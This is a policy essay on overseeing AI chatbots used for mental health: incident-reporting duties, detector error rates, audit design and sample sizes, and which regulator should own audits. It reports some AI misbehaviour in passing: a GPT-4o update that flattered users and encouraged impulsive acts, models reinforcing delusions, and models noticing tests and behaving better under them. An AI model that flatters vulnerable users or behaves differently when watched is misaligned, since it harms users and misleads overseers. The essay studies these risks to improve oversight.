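The manufacturer of a registered therapy app would have to report the overdose to the MHRA. Great Britain tightened its rules on post-market surveillance on 16 June 2025, and the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* lists three conditions for a serious incident: something has happened or come to light, the manufacturer's device is a suspected contributory cause, and the result was or might have been a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Indirect harm counts, and one of the MHRA's examples is delayed or inappropriate treatment, which fairly describes offering a breathing exercise to a suicidal man.

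The manufacturer must report a serious public health threat within two days of learning of it, a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration within ten days, and any other serious incident within 15. "Unanticipated" means the manufacturer's risk analysis doesn't cover the situation. Any competent maker of a therapy app would have listed missed suicide risk as a hazard, so it would probably have 15 days to report the overdose in Leeds, or ten if the man had died. The manufacturer must then investigate and answer the MHRA's questions within three working days. The final report has no legal deadline.

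The threshold for reporting is low. The MHRA tells manufacturers to report an incident if they are unsure whether they have to, and near misses are also reportable. A manufacturer can't dismiss an incident as misuse if poor design or unclear instructions contributed to it. A test result can also be reportable if it reveals a fault that could lead to serious harm. If a registered chatbot did as badly as Grok did in the tests by Liao and colleagues, its maker might therefore have to report the finding before anyone was hurt.

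But the manufacturer has to find out about the incident first. The man, his family or his doctor can tell the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports about medicines and devices from professionals and the public. Scotland has a different route for devices, according to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*. The MHRA passes the report to the manufacturer, which must investigate it. If the MHRA decides the incident was serious, the manufacturer must treat it as serious even if it disagrees.

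Few people are likely to send such a report. In a 2025 study for the MHRA, the research firm Woodnewton asked 200 people, including users of mental health apps, teenagers, therapists and GPs, about reporting harm. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report harm from an app. Most users said they wouldn't report harm at all, because they didn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. If a professional had recommended the app, though, they would probably tell that person. Sending a Yellow Card also doesn't get the sender treatment or compensation. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson.

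EU device law uses nearly the same definition of a serious incident and the same three deadlines, but manufacturers report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. According to Taylor Wessing's *Updated post-market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK* (2023), EU manufacturers may not have to report side-effects that they expected and documented, while British law has no such exception. Some effective treatments for phobias make people more anxious at first, so the manufacturer of a therapy app might file more individual reports in Britain than in Ireland for the same harm.

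In the US, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. Patients and doctors in private practice can report through the FDA's MedWatch scheme but don't have to. The FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database, with a warning that a report doesn't prove the device was at fault.

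### If the chatbot is a general assistant

Suppose the man was using ChatGPT. His sister could still fill in a Yellow Card, and the MHRA has edited the scheme's website to make clearer that it takes reports about digital mental health products, but its advice to the public mentions the scheme only for harm from a "regulated" technology. The MHRA could reconsider ChatGPT's intended purpose because of her report. Unless it concluded that ChatGPT was a device, nobody would have to investigate what happened to her brother. The same limit applies to MedWatch in the US and to the national device authorities in the EU.

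The British rules apply to devices "regardless of certification", according to the MHRA's *Introduction and scope*, so being unregistered does not in itself exempt a device. If ChatGPT counts as a device in law, OpenAI must already send the MHRA these reports. Whether anyone has to report a death therefore depends on how the dispute about intended purpose is resolved.

A coroner investigating a ChatGPT user's death can examine the person's chats whether or not ChatGPT is legally a medical device. Coroners in England and Wales who see a risk of future deaths must write to whoever could reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. In 2022, a coroner wrote to several social media companies after investigating the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. The companies had to reply but didn't have to change anything. Coroners' investigations also don't cover harm to people who survive.

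### What counts as a serious incident under AI law

The EU AI Act comes closest to a reporting duty for general assistants. The makers of the most capable foundation models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, including those in which the AI directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't depend on a medical purpose. Once a company learns that its model was involved, the Code of Practice gives it 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to physical or mental health.

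On a plain reading, OpenAI would have to report a similar overdose in Lyon if it knew about the conversation and thought it reasonably likely that ChatGPT had contributed. OpenAI could object that these duties exist to control systemic risks and that one bad reply is not one. The definition gives that objection little support, but the AI Office would have to decide how many individual cases it wants to receive.

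The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems has been delayed along with the other high-risk requirements. It will add little for therapy chatbots that are medical devices, because device law already covers injuries and their makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers events such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but not a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

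Voluntary databases have the broadest definitions. A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts any *alleged* harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news. Both are useful records of cases that reach journalists or the courts, though the man in Leeds would probably appear in neither. They also can't make a company confirm or explain anything.

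| Scheme | What counts | Deadline after a death | Does it cover a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK device rules | Death or serious deterioration in health, or a risk of either | 10 days | Only if it is a device |
| EU device rules | Nearly the same | 10 days | Only if it is a device |
| US device rules | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one | Usually 30 days | Only if it is a device |
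| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, among other harms | 10 days | Probably, if the maker knows its model was involved |
| California's frontier model law | Catastrophic harm or loss of control, among others | 15 days | Yes, but not for one user's suicide |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Yes, but reporting is voluntary |

### What only the company can see

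The hospital in Leeds knows about the overdose and OpenAI has the chat, but probably neither has both pieces of information. Nobody can connect the two unless the man or his family tells someone. The chat may also be lost, since OpenAI's stated policy is to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a legal reason to keep them.

The company also knows which version of the model wrote the reply, which hidden instructions it was following and what it remembered from earlier conversations. These details matter because a product's behaviour can change overnight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users more and, by the company's account, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly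 off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. People outside the company could see that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, but they couldn't count how many users in a crisis had talked to that version or compare its replies to them with the previous version's.

Companies publish some of what they see. OpenAI has published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, along with scores for how well its models reply in such conversations. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship, which is a much broader category. Neither company regularly publishes how many dangerous conversations its software misses, how the rates change between model versions, or what happened to the users afterwards. They have some good reasons, since a detailed description of a detector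 would help people evade it and the companies mostly don't know the outcomes themselves.

From July 2027, companies covered by California's companion chatbot law must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A high number could mean that many users were in danger, that the system for detecting danger worked well, or that it reacted to every mention of sadness.

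### An illustrative detector

Automatic detection is the only practical way to find dangerous conversations among a billion users, but it makes many mistakes when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show suicidal planning. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About 88% of the users it flags would then be flagged by mistake.

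| Out of 1 million users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 who show suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 |
| 998,500 who don't | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 are planning suicide. About 12% of flags are correct, even though the detector classifies about 99% of users correctly. Most flags are wrong because users who are not planning suicide far outnumber those who are.

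Having only 12% of flags correct is quite good if a flag makes the assistant ask a gentle question or show a helpline number, since many of the people it wrongly flags will be unhappy and won't mind being asked. It is much worse if a flag sends someone's conversation to a stranger. A billion weekly users would produce about 11.3 million flags a week, and checking them at five minutes each would take around 25,000 full-time reviewers. If the errors fell at random each week, the detector would wrongly flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. But the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as crime novelists and people who are grieving.

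If only 12% of flags are correct, that is far too low for emergency contact. Out of every 100 calls to a relative or the police, 88 would be mistakes, and each could reveal something the user had chosen not to tell their family. The company could make the detector stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users and caught 60% of those planning suicide, nearly half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 600 people planning suicide in every million users instead of 150.

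When OpenAI's software detects that a teenager with a linked parent account may be in danger, trained staff review the case before they alert the parent. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer threats against other people. Human review makes sense before the company contacts anyone else about a user, but it can't help users the software fails to flag.

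### What the third phase of the AI Airlock will test

The third phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock sandbox will test how developers, regulators and healthcare providers can safely monitor AI devices once they are in use, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The agency will use the results in its guidance. Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November. It had not named any participants when it opened the separate mental health Airlock on 23 November.

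The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock, which ended in May 2026, had already examined surveillance together with planned changes to devices. One test case was a tool that summarises text using a language model. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* discusses whether a manufacturer's advance plan for changes could include replacing the model, for example Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The test used synthetic data, so it could not show how patients respond to a new model. The third phase will use real products, and the MHRA has also promised draft guidance on managing changes by the end of December.

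None of this obliges the maker of a general assistant to take part. But the MHRA's *AI Airlock* says the third phase is open to academics and developers of related technology as well as device manufacturers. Someone could use it to develop a way of spotting when a new model handles distress worse than the old one. That method would work on ChatGPT too, though it might not be applied there or anywhere else. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU and the US all moved oversight of medical AI towards real-world use this year, and warns that the benefits depend on proper enforcement and funding.

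### Compulsory reporting and the objections to it

The argument for requiring companies to report harm is that nobody else can. Users rarely complain, doctors don't see the chats, and journalists find only the worst cases. Voluntary reporting also makes a company that looks hard for harm and publishes what it finds appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Browne Jacobson note that respondents to the National Commission widely supported a central reporting system, although the respondents had AI medical devices in mind. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), the head of England's health safety investigator also asked for easy ways for patients to raise concerns. That would help, but a user whose delusion the chatbot affirms is unlikely to complain.

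Privacy is a serious objection to reporting. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if they thought a regulator might read them. But a report could leave out the conversation and give only the model version, the user's age group, the kind of failure and, if the company knows it, the outcome. Outcomes are harder to report, because a company could learn them only by following up with people who never agreed to that. It would be better to invite users, inside the app, to report what happened, and to accept that the data will be incomplete. Users in the Woodnewton research suggested a similar approach, in which periodic check-ins would pass strongly negative answers on to the Yellow Card scheme.

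Medical device manufacturers must report harm when they suspect their product contributed to it, even without proof. The difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a suicide therefore does not rule out reporting. This approach works for heart valves, which have few users and fail in recognisable ways. It works less well for a product that a large part of the population uses, because requiring a report on every suicide by a recent user would overwhelm the regulator with deaths unrelated to the product.

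ABHI, the trade body for British health technology companies, told the MHRA that harm from information systems is indirect, and that finding it requires performance monitoring "rather than 'smoking gun' events". This seems right, and it suggests a narrower reporting duty than device law imposes. Companies would report individual cases only if they knew of serious harm and the assistant had clearly failed, for example by encouraging a suicide plan or giving a method. Otherwise they would report rates, such as how often each new version mishandled sampled conversations about suicide, psychosis or mania. If the rate doubled after an update, a regulator could ask for a correction without proving that the update had caused a death.

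A company with a duty to report failures would still decide what counts as a failure and do the counting itself. Companies that face lawsuits have a reason to undercount. In the US, a medical device report is not an admission that the device caused harm, and legislators could give chatbot makers the same assurance. Legislators would also need someone outside the company to check the figures.

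## How an audit of a general assistant for mental health would work

Outsiders could check a company's figures through a *sector audit*, an independent test of a general assistant in one field, here mental health, against stated criteria. The auditors would first decide which uses to cover and what counts as a good answer. They would then create test conversations, run them on the released product, and grade the answers. Finally, they would compare the results with real use, publish the results, and repeat the tests after updates. Researchers have tried nearly all of these steps, but no law in the UK, the EU or the US requires the whole sequence for a general assistant.

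### Scope and pass criteria

A general assistant has too many uses to test them all, and broad uses are harder to benchmark than narrow clinical ones, as Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*. A practical audit would therefore cover a few uses, such as conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and ordinary low mood.

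The maker's disclaimer shouldn't decide what an audit covers. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that certification of health chatbots should depend on what a system can do, not on how its maker markets it, and the same principle would suit an audit.

An audit should cover low mood, even though it is rarely an emergency. An audit that covered only emergencies could pass an assistant that treats every sad message as an emergency. Most tests concentrate on emergencies, as OpenAI noted when it released MentalHealthBench. That benchmark also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else.

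The auditors then need criteria. Suppose a woman writes that her family would be better off without her. Clinicians might require the assistant to ask directly whether she is thinking of suicide, give her a crisis line and encourage her to tell someone she trusts. People who have been suicidal may notice what clinicians miss, such as how it feels to get a phone number instead of an answer.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Its developers, mostly from the US mental health company Spring Health, took public comments for 60 days, including from people with lived experience. The test has five criteria: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). On each, a conversation can be rated best practice, suboptimal or potentially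 very harmful. A conversation gets the worst rating if the chatbot never gives a crisis contact to a user who needs one.

VERA-MH produces a grid of 20 numbers and sets no pass mark. Auditors would have to choose one before they saw the results, such as fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with suicidal users getting the worst rating. Clinicians can say which replies are dangerous, but how many to accept is partly a political question.

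### Test conversations and simulated patients

The simplest tests use conversations written in advance. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 of them and 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model under test writes the next reply, and a second model checks which criteria the reply meets and adds up the points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 models outscored doctors.

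A dangerous reply can still get a high total score, because it can earn points for clarity while missing a suicide risk. HealthBench also covers 26 medical specialties, so its overall score is a weak measure of how well a chatbot handles mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) addresses the second problem by extracting HealthBench's mental health conversations, which clinicians then reviewed.

Conversations written in advance also can't adapt to the assistant's replies, so newer tests have an AI model play the patient. For VERA-MH, clinicians defined 100 characters who differ in age, isolation, suicide risk and how openly they talk about that risk. A model plays each character in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated patients wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model to write as the character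 would, and to end the conversation if the chatbot stopped being useful.

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation tested 77 model versions in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide. However, most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

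The company Scale AI found a different weakness with its DistressBench test. In about 35% of the test's conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a crisis but didn't refer the user to help such as a suicide hotline, according to Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*. The figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as that title suggests. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes the same pattern. This pattern is consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models connect users to human support more often than older ones did, since newer models may have improved and still fall short.

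All these results depend on how well a model can imitate a person in distress. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH. On a scale of one to five, the simulated patients averaged 3.4 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how realistically they wrote. The patients were supposed to differ in how openly they talked about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore not contain the mix its designers planned, which matters because people who hint at suicide are harder to recognise than people who say so openly.

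### Who grades the answers

Clinicians can't read 50,000 conversations for every audit, so researchers have a model grade them, then check a sample of its grades against human ratings. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between GPT-4o, as the grader, and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The Decoder reports a similar result for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

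The clinicians still disagreed on about a quarter of ratings. Most often, one of them saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. They all worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same criteria, so clinicians from different services would probably agree less.

A model judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss dangerous cases. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. *CounselBench* (2025) reports worse results, with model judges systematically overrating replies to mental health questions and overlooking safety concerns that experts had flagged. Nine models graded those replies using the same criteria as the experts, according to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*. VERA-MH may do better because it now gives the judge up to 35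 narrow questions, most with a yes or no answer, so a reply's fluency is less likely to affect its rating.

An auditor should therefore use judges from several companies, and have clinicians check a random sample as well as every conversation that a judge flags. If clinicians read only the flagged conversations, they would never find the failures the judges missed.

Even perfect grading would show only whether an assistant follows clinical advice, not whether its users get better. Whether scores predict what happens to users is still unknown. Companies could help test this when they release an update to some users before others. A month later, consenting users in both groups could answer questions about their mood and whether they had sought help. If versions with higher scores repeatedly led to better reported outcomes, the scores would deserve more trust. Such a study could still miss rare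 outcomes such as suicide attempts.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous reply in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which is the upper 95% limit on the failure rate. An auditor therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,750 tests in total. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the auditor needs about 3,750 tests even if it detects none.

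Existing tests are much smaller. Belli and colleagues recommend 200 conversations for each chatbot, so a perfect result would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, a 1.5% failure rate would affect 22,500 of them. Only 60 of the 200 conversations involve a high-risk character, so a perfect result for that group would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

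The cost of clinicians' time is a bigger obstacle to auditing more conversations than the cost of running them. Belli and colleagues estimate that a standard run costs about $220, so 3,000 conversations would cost roughly $3,300. Checking them all would take 750 hours if a clinician spent 15 minutes on each.

Making the tests independent is harder. An auditor could reach 3,000 conversations by running 100 characters 30 times each, but an assistant that responds well to a character once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per character and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies this adjustment to 3,000 clean conversations.

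| Similarity between runs (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

An auditor who sees no failures can't measure how similar they would have been to one another, and would have to estimate that similarity from an older model that did fail. Simulated patients can be very repetitive. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models answer a standard questionnaire as patients, 50 times under each set of conditions. For 30% of the combinations of question and conditions, all 50 answers were identical.

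Repeat runs are still useful for comparing products. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a set of tests with simulated users that isn't specific to mental health, ran two models three times each. A model's pass rate typically varied by one or two percentage points between runs, while the gap between the two models was at least 8.9 points, so the ranking was reliable. But to find out how an assistant treats users outside the test, 3,000 different characters are much better than 100 characters repeated 30 times, as long as they aren't all variations on the same few stories.

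Long conversations also weaken the calculation. Twenty good replies in one conversation count as one test, because each reply depends on what came before. Moore and colleagues found that failure rates can also rise as conversations get longer. VERA-MH stops after 30 turns and starts every conversation without memory of previous ones. Even 3,000 results without a failure would be little evidence of how an assistant responds to a man who has talked to it every night for six months.

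Strictly, the count restarts at zero whenever the company changes the model, and Ong and colleagues list the effect of such changes as unknown. A workable compromise would be to run the full set for each new model and a few hundred conversations after smaller updates, returning to the full set if any result gets worse. The smaller set would have to cover more than suicide, since the problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was that it flattered people.

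### Levels of access

What auditors can learn depends on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Testing what users get, including helpline banners and memory | Large tests are slow, and the company may not say which version is answering |
| Developer interface (API) | Thousands of conversations at low cost | The app's own instructions, banners and memory |
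| Internal logs | Measuring real use and finding dangers nobody thought to test | What happened to users after they left |
| Staff-like access | Questioning employees, reading internal tests and checking whether the company acted on warnings | Less independence, because the auditors rely on the company's cooperation and may come to share its views |

The difference between the app and the API is less predictable than Cantor and colleagues' results suggest. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study this difference, found that the apps weren't generally safer apart from their helpline banners. The two results may differ because Cantor and colleagues asked single, blunt questions, which a company's filters can easily catch, while Transluce simulated whole conversations. Auditors can't assume that the API is a fair substitute for the app or a worst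 case, so they should run at least part of the test on the app.

VERA-MH runs only through the API and does not assess banners, timers or any handover to a human. That makes it suitable for quick checks before release. Its scores could be too low for a product that relies on those features, and too high for one whose app adds instructions that make the model more agreeable.

Auditors can check whether their tests resemble real use only by comparing them with chat logs. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. An auditor could go further without having free access to conversations by writing questions for the company's software to answer across millions of chats, with only the totals leaving the company. Clinicians could then read a small sample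 of chats from users who had agreed to it. Removing names doesn't protect users enough, because someone who describes her job, her divorce and her town may still be easy to identify.

The hardest thing to find in the logs is danger that the company's own detector missed. With the illustrative detector described earlier, only about one in 6,600 unflagged users would be planning suicide, so reading unflagged chats at random would find very few of them. A better method would be to run a second, separately built detector and have clinicians read the conversations that only one of the two flags. This would still miss the people neither detector flags.

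An audit report should give readers enough detail to judge the audit. Transluce published its transcripts, criteria and scores, and a template of the legal agreements it had signed with the three companies. A report should also include the exact version tested, the number of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, who paid for the audit and what the company could keep out of the report. Liu and Liu want developers to monitor unsafe advice separately for different groups of users. That would show whether an assistant is safe for adults but not for teenagers, though each group would need its own few thousand tests.

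### The Veterans Affairs review

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who oversees the department independently, has audited general chat tools used in health care. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on 11 June, examined how staff used VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in patient care. It didn't cover veterans' own use of chatbots and wasn't specific to mental health.

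The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders. They sorted 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app and found that 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes about patients. The department gave staff general training but didn't check the prompts or the tools' output.

The department had classified another product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact". That meant testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards. Staff were using the chat tools for much the same job, but the department hadn't classified those as high-impact. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected this comparison because a search engine finds pages, while these tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

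The inspectors also searched the department's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which notes a chat tool had helped to write.

The review recommended that the department define the permitted clinical uses of general chat tools and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them, and make AI risks part of its patient safety programmes. The department accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two fully, with a target of April 2027. It had already added a patient safety representative to an AI committee in response to an interim warning in January.

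The review describes no tests of the tools' answers. For error rates, it relied on an outside study in which 1.5% of AI-written content in clinical notes was made up, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect a patient's care if left uncorrected. The inspectors therefore couldn't say how often VA GPT was wrong. They did find that the people introducing the tools had barely spoken to the people responsible for patient safety, which simulated conversations would not have shown. An audit of ChatGPT would need both kinds of evidence. The inspectors had legal authority over the department they examined, while Transluce depended on agreements with the companies.

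### How an audit could mislead

Companies can train their models on a test once it is public. VERA-MH generates new conversations every time but reuses the same 100 characters, and Belli and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a model to them or publish only its best results. Spring Health has used the test on its own product, an AI that helps people prepare for their first therapy session. Mathew's *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* reports that the product outperformed general chatbots, and that its score rose from 76 to 82 out of 100 after the company changed how it supports users while they wait for a human. The improvement may well be real, but the company helped write the test, used it to decide what to fix, and then cited the new score to promote its product.

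Auditors could guard against companies fitting their products to the test by keeping some characters secret, replacing them regularly and publishing the old ones. If a product scores 82 on the public characters and 75 on the secret ones, the company has probably fitted it to the public ones. But outside clinicians can't object to a badly designed secret character until the auditors have stopped using it.

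A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Developers have reported models saying so in their written reasoning. Simulated patients can provide clues that the conversation is a test, and clinicians in the VERA-MH study complained that the patients repeated themselves. More realistic characters help, but it is hard to prove that they are realistic enough. With access to logs, auditors could compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real conversations. If it did much better in the tests, they shouldn't trust the score. Auditors should also use ordinary accounts, so that the company can't give them special treatment.

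The criteria can reward the wrong behaviour. VERA-MH rates failing to offer crisis resources when someone needs them as potentially very harmful, and seeing suicide risk where there is none as only suboptimal. Like the state crisis protocols, this ranking gives companies a reason to show helpline numbers too readily, though it makes sense for any single conversation. A standard run also can't measure overreaction well, because only ten of the 100 characters have no suicide risk, and they account for just 20 conversations.

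An audit could allow dangerous replies in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with suicidal users, and unnecessary crisis referrals in fewer than one in 20 conversations about ordinary low mood. Clinicians and people with lived experience would also grade whether the replies about low mood were helpful. An assistant that refused to discuss mental health would therefore fail, even if few of its replies were dangerous.

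## Whether health regulators or AI institutes should own the audits

A sector audit needs an owner to choose which uses to cover, set the pass mark, publish the results and respond to failures. Public bodies already do part of this work. Health regulators judge whether medical products are safe enough to sell, and AI institutes test what advanced models can do.

### What an owner would need

Anyone can test the public version of ChatGPT, as Cantor and colleagues did. Whoever owns the audits would also need the legal power to see what a company won't share, such as chat logs, and to make the company fix or withdraw a version that fails. They would need clinical knowledge to judge, for example, whether a cheerful reply to a man who has stopped sleeping and feels wonderful is harmless or dangerous. They would also need people who know how to test models, and access to those models, ideally before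 release.

The body that owns the audits should be independent of the companies and of ministers, who may want those companies to invest in their country. It has to work quickly, since a large company replaces its model every few months. Its remit also has to cover products that aren't medical devices, or a company could end the audit by pointing to a disclaimer that its chatbot isn't one.

A body that lacks psychiatrists or engineers can hire them within a year or so, and a parliament can widen its remit in a single act. Independence is harder to add later, particularly once the body relies on companies' goodwill for access.

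### The case for health regulators

Health regulators already decide how much risk a benefit justifies, and setting a pass mark for an audit requires the same judgement. In the UK, NICE does this for psychological treatments. In 2023 it conditionally recommended that the NHS use eight digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety while more evidence was gathered. The FDA can call on outside psychiatrists, as it did for its 2025 committee meeting on AI therapy. The EU has panels of medical experts who advise on high-risk devices.

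These regulators also have strong powers over medical devices. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, the MHRA can demand information, order a company to comply with device law and suspend a product's supply. A company that ignores such an order commits a crime. The National Commission wants these powers strengthened, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The FDA can inspect manufacturers, order a recall if a device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm, and ask a court to stop sales. National authorities in the EU can inspect companies without notice and make them withdraw a dangerous device.

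Health regulators would also know what to do with the results. If an audit found that a new model encouraged people to stop taking lithium, the MHRA could compare that finding with Yellow Card reports, and it already knows how to warn doctors. An AI institute would have to build connections to the reporting system and to doctors.

### Where health regulators fall short

All these powers apply only if the product is a medical device. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are still on sale in the UK, the EU and the US without being registered as medical devices, so health regulators haven't forced their makers to register or withdraw them, whatever they may have said in private. The FDA's warning letter to WHOOP concerned a wearable, not a chatbot. The FDA has authorised no chatbot for mental health care, so it has no approved product to compare a general assistant with. GAO reports that experts think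 it is too early for any chatbot to replace professional care.

Regulators that don't need to establish a medical purpose have moved faster. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the app's maker €5 million. In March 2023 the authority made a similar order against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks. These cases show that a European regulator can stop a general assistant within days if it has the legal power, but not that a data protection authority can judge a chatbot's reply to someone with psychosis.

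EU notified bodies are also a poor fit because they assess a device only when its manufacturer applies and pays. They have no power to examine an assistant whose maker never applies. Certification also often takes more than a year.

Health regulators may be large enough to do the audits. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 conversations on each of four topics for 12 new models a year. If clinicians spent 15 minutes on each of those 144,000 conversations, the work would occupy about 22 of them full time. If they read only a tenth, two or three could do it. Even 22 clinicians is a modest number for a national regulator, but it would need money for the work. The MHRA and the FDA charge device companies fees, which the makers of general assistants don't pay. The MHRA and NICE developed their guidance on mental health software with money from Wellcome, a charitable foundation. In March 2025 the US health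 department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect device reviewers, but an audit would need additional staff.

The slow pace of regulation is a more serious problem. The UK government announced the National Commission in September 2025. The Commission's first recommendation covered how to decide which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and the MHRA will begin consulting on that in 2027. The government has promised a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. Between the Commission's launch and the start of that consultation, OpenAI will have gone from GPT-5 to at least GPT-6. But writing rules takes longer than running tests, so this doesn't prove that the MHRA would audit slowly once it had the authority. The government has also funded the AI Airlock for three more years, which should give the agency more practice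 with real products.

A company that denies any medical purpose would have the same reason to avoid an MHRA audit as to avoid the Airlock. Parliament could remove that reason by stating in law that taking part in an audit is not evidence of a medical purpose.

### What the AI institutes may do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand a model or stop its release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and measurements and doesn't regulate. Like AISI, CAISI tests companies' models under agreements with them. A company that disliked an AISI or CAISI audit of its chatbot's replies to suicidal users could decline the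 next one.

The EU AI Office is different because it enforces a law and can order a model's maker to restrict or withdraw the model. But it can act only on breaches of the AI Act and on systemic risks, and the Act sets no clinical standard.

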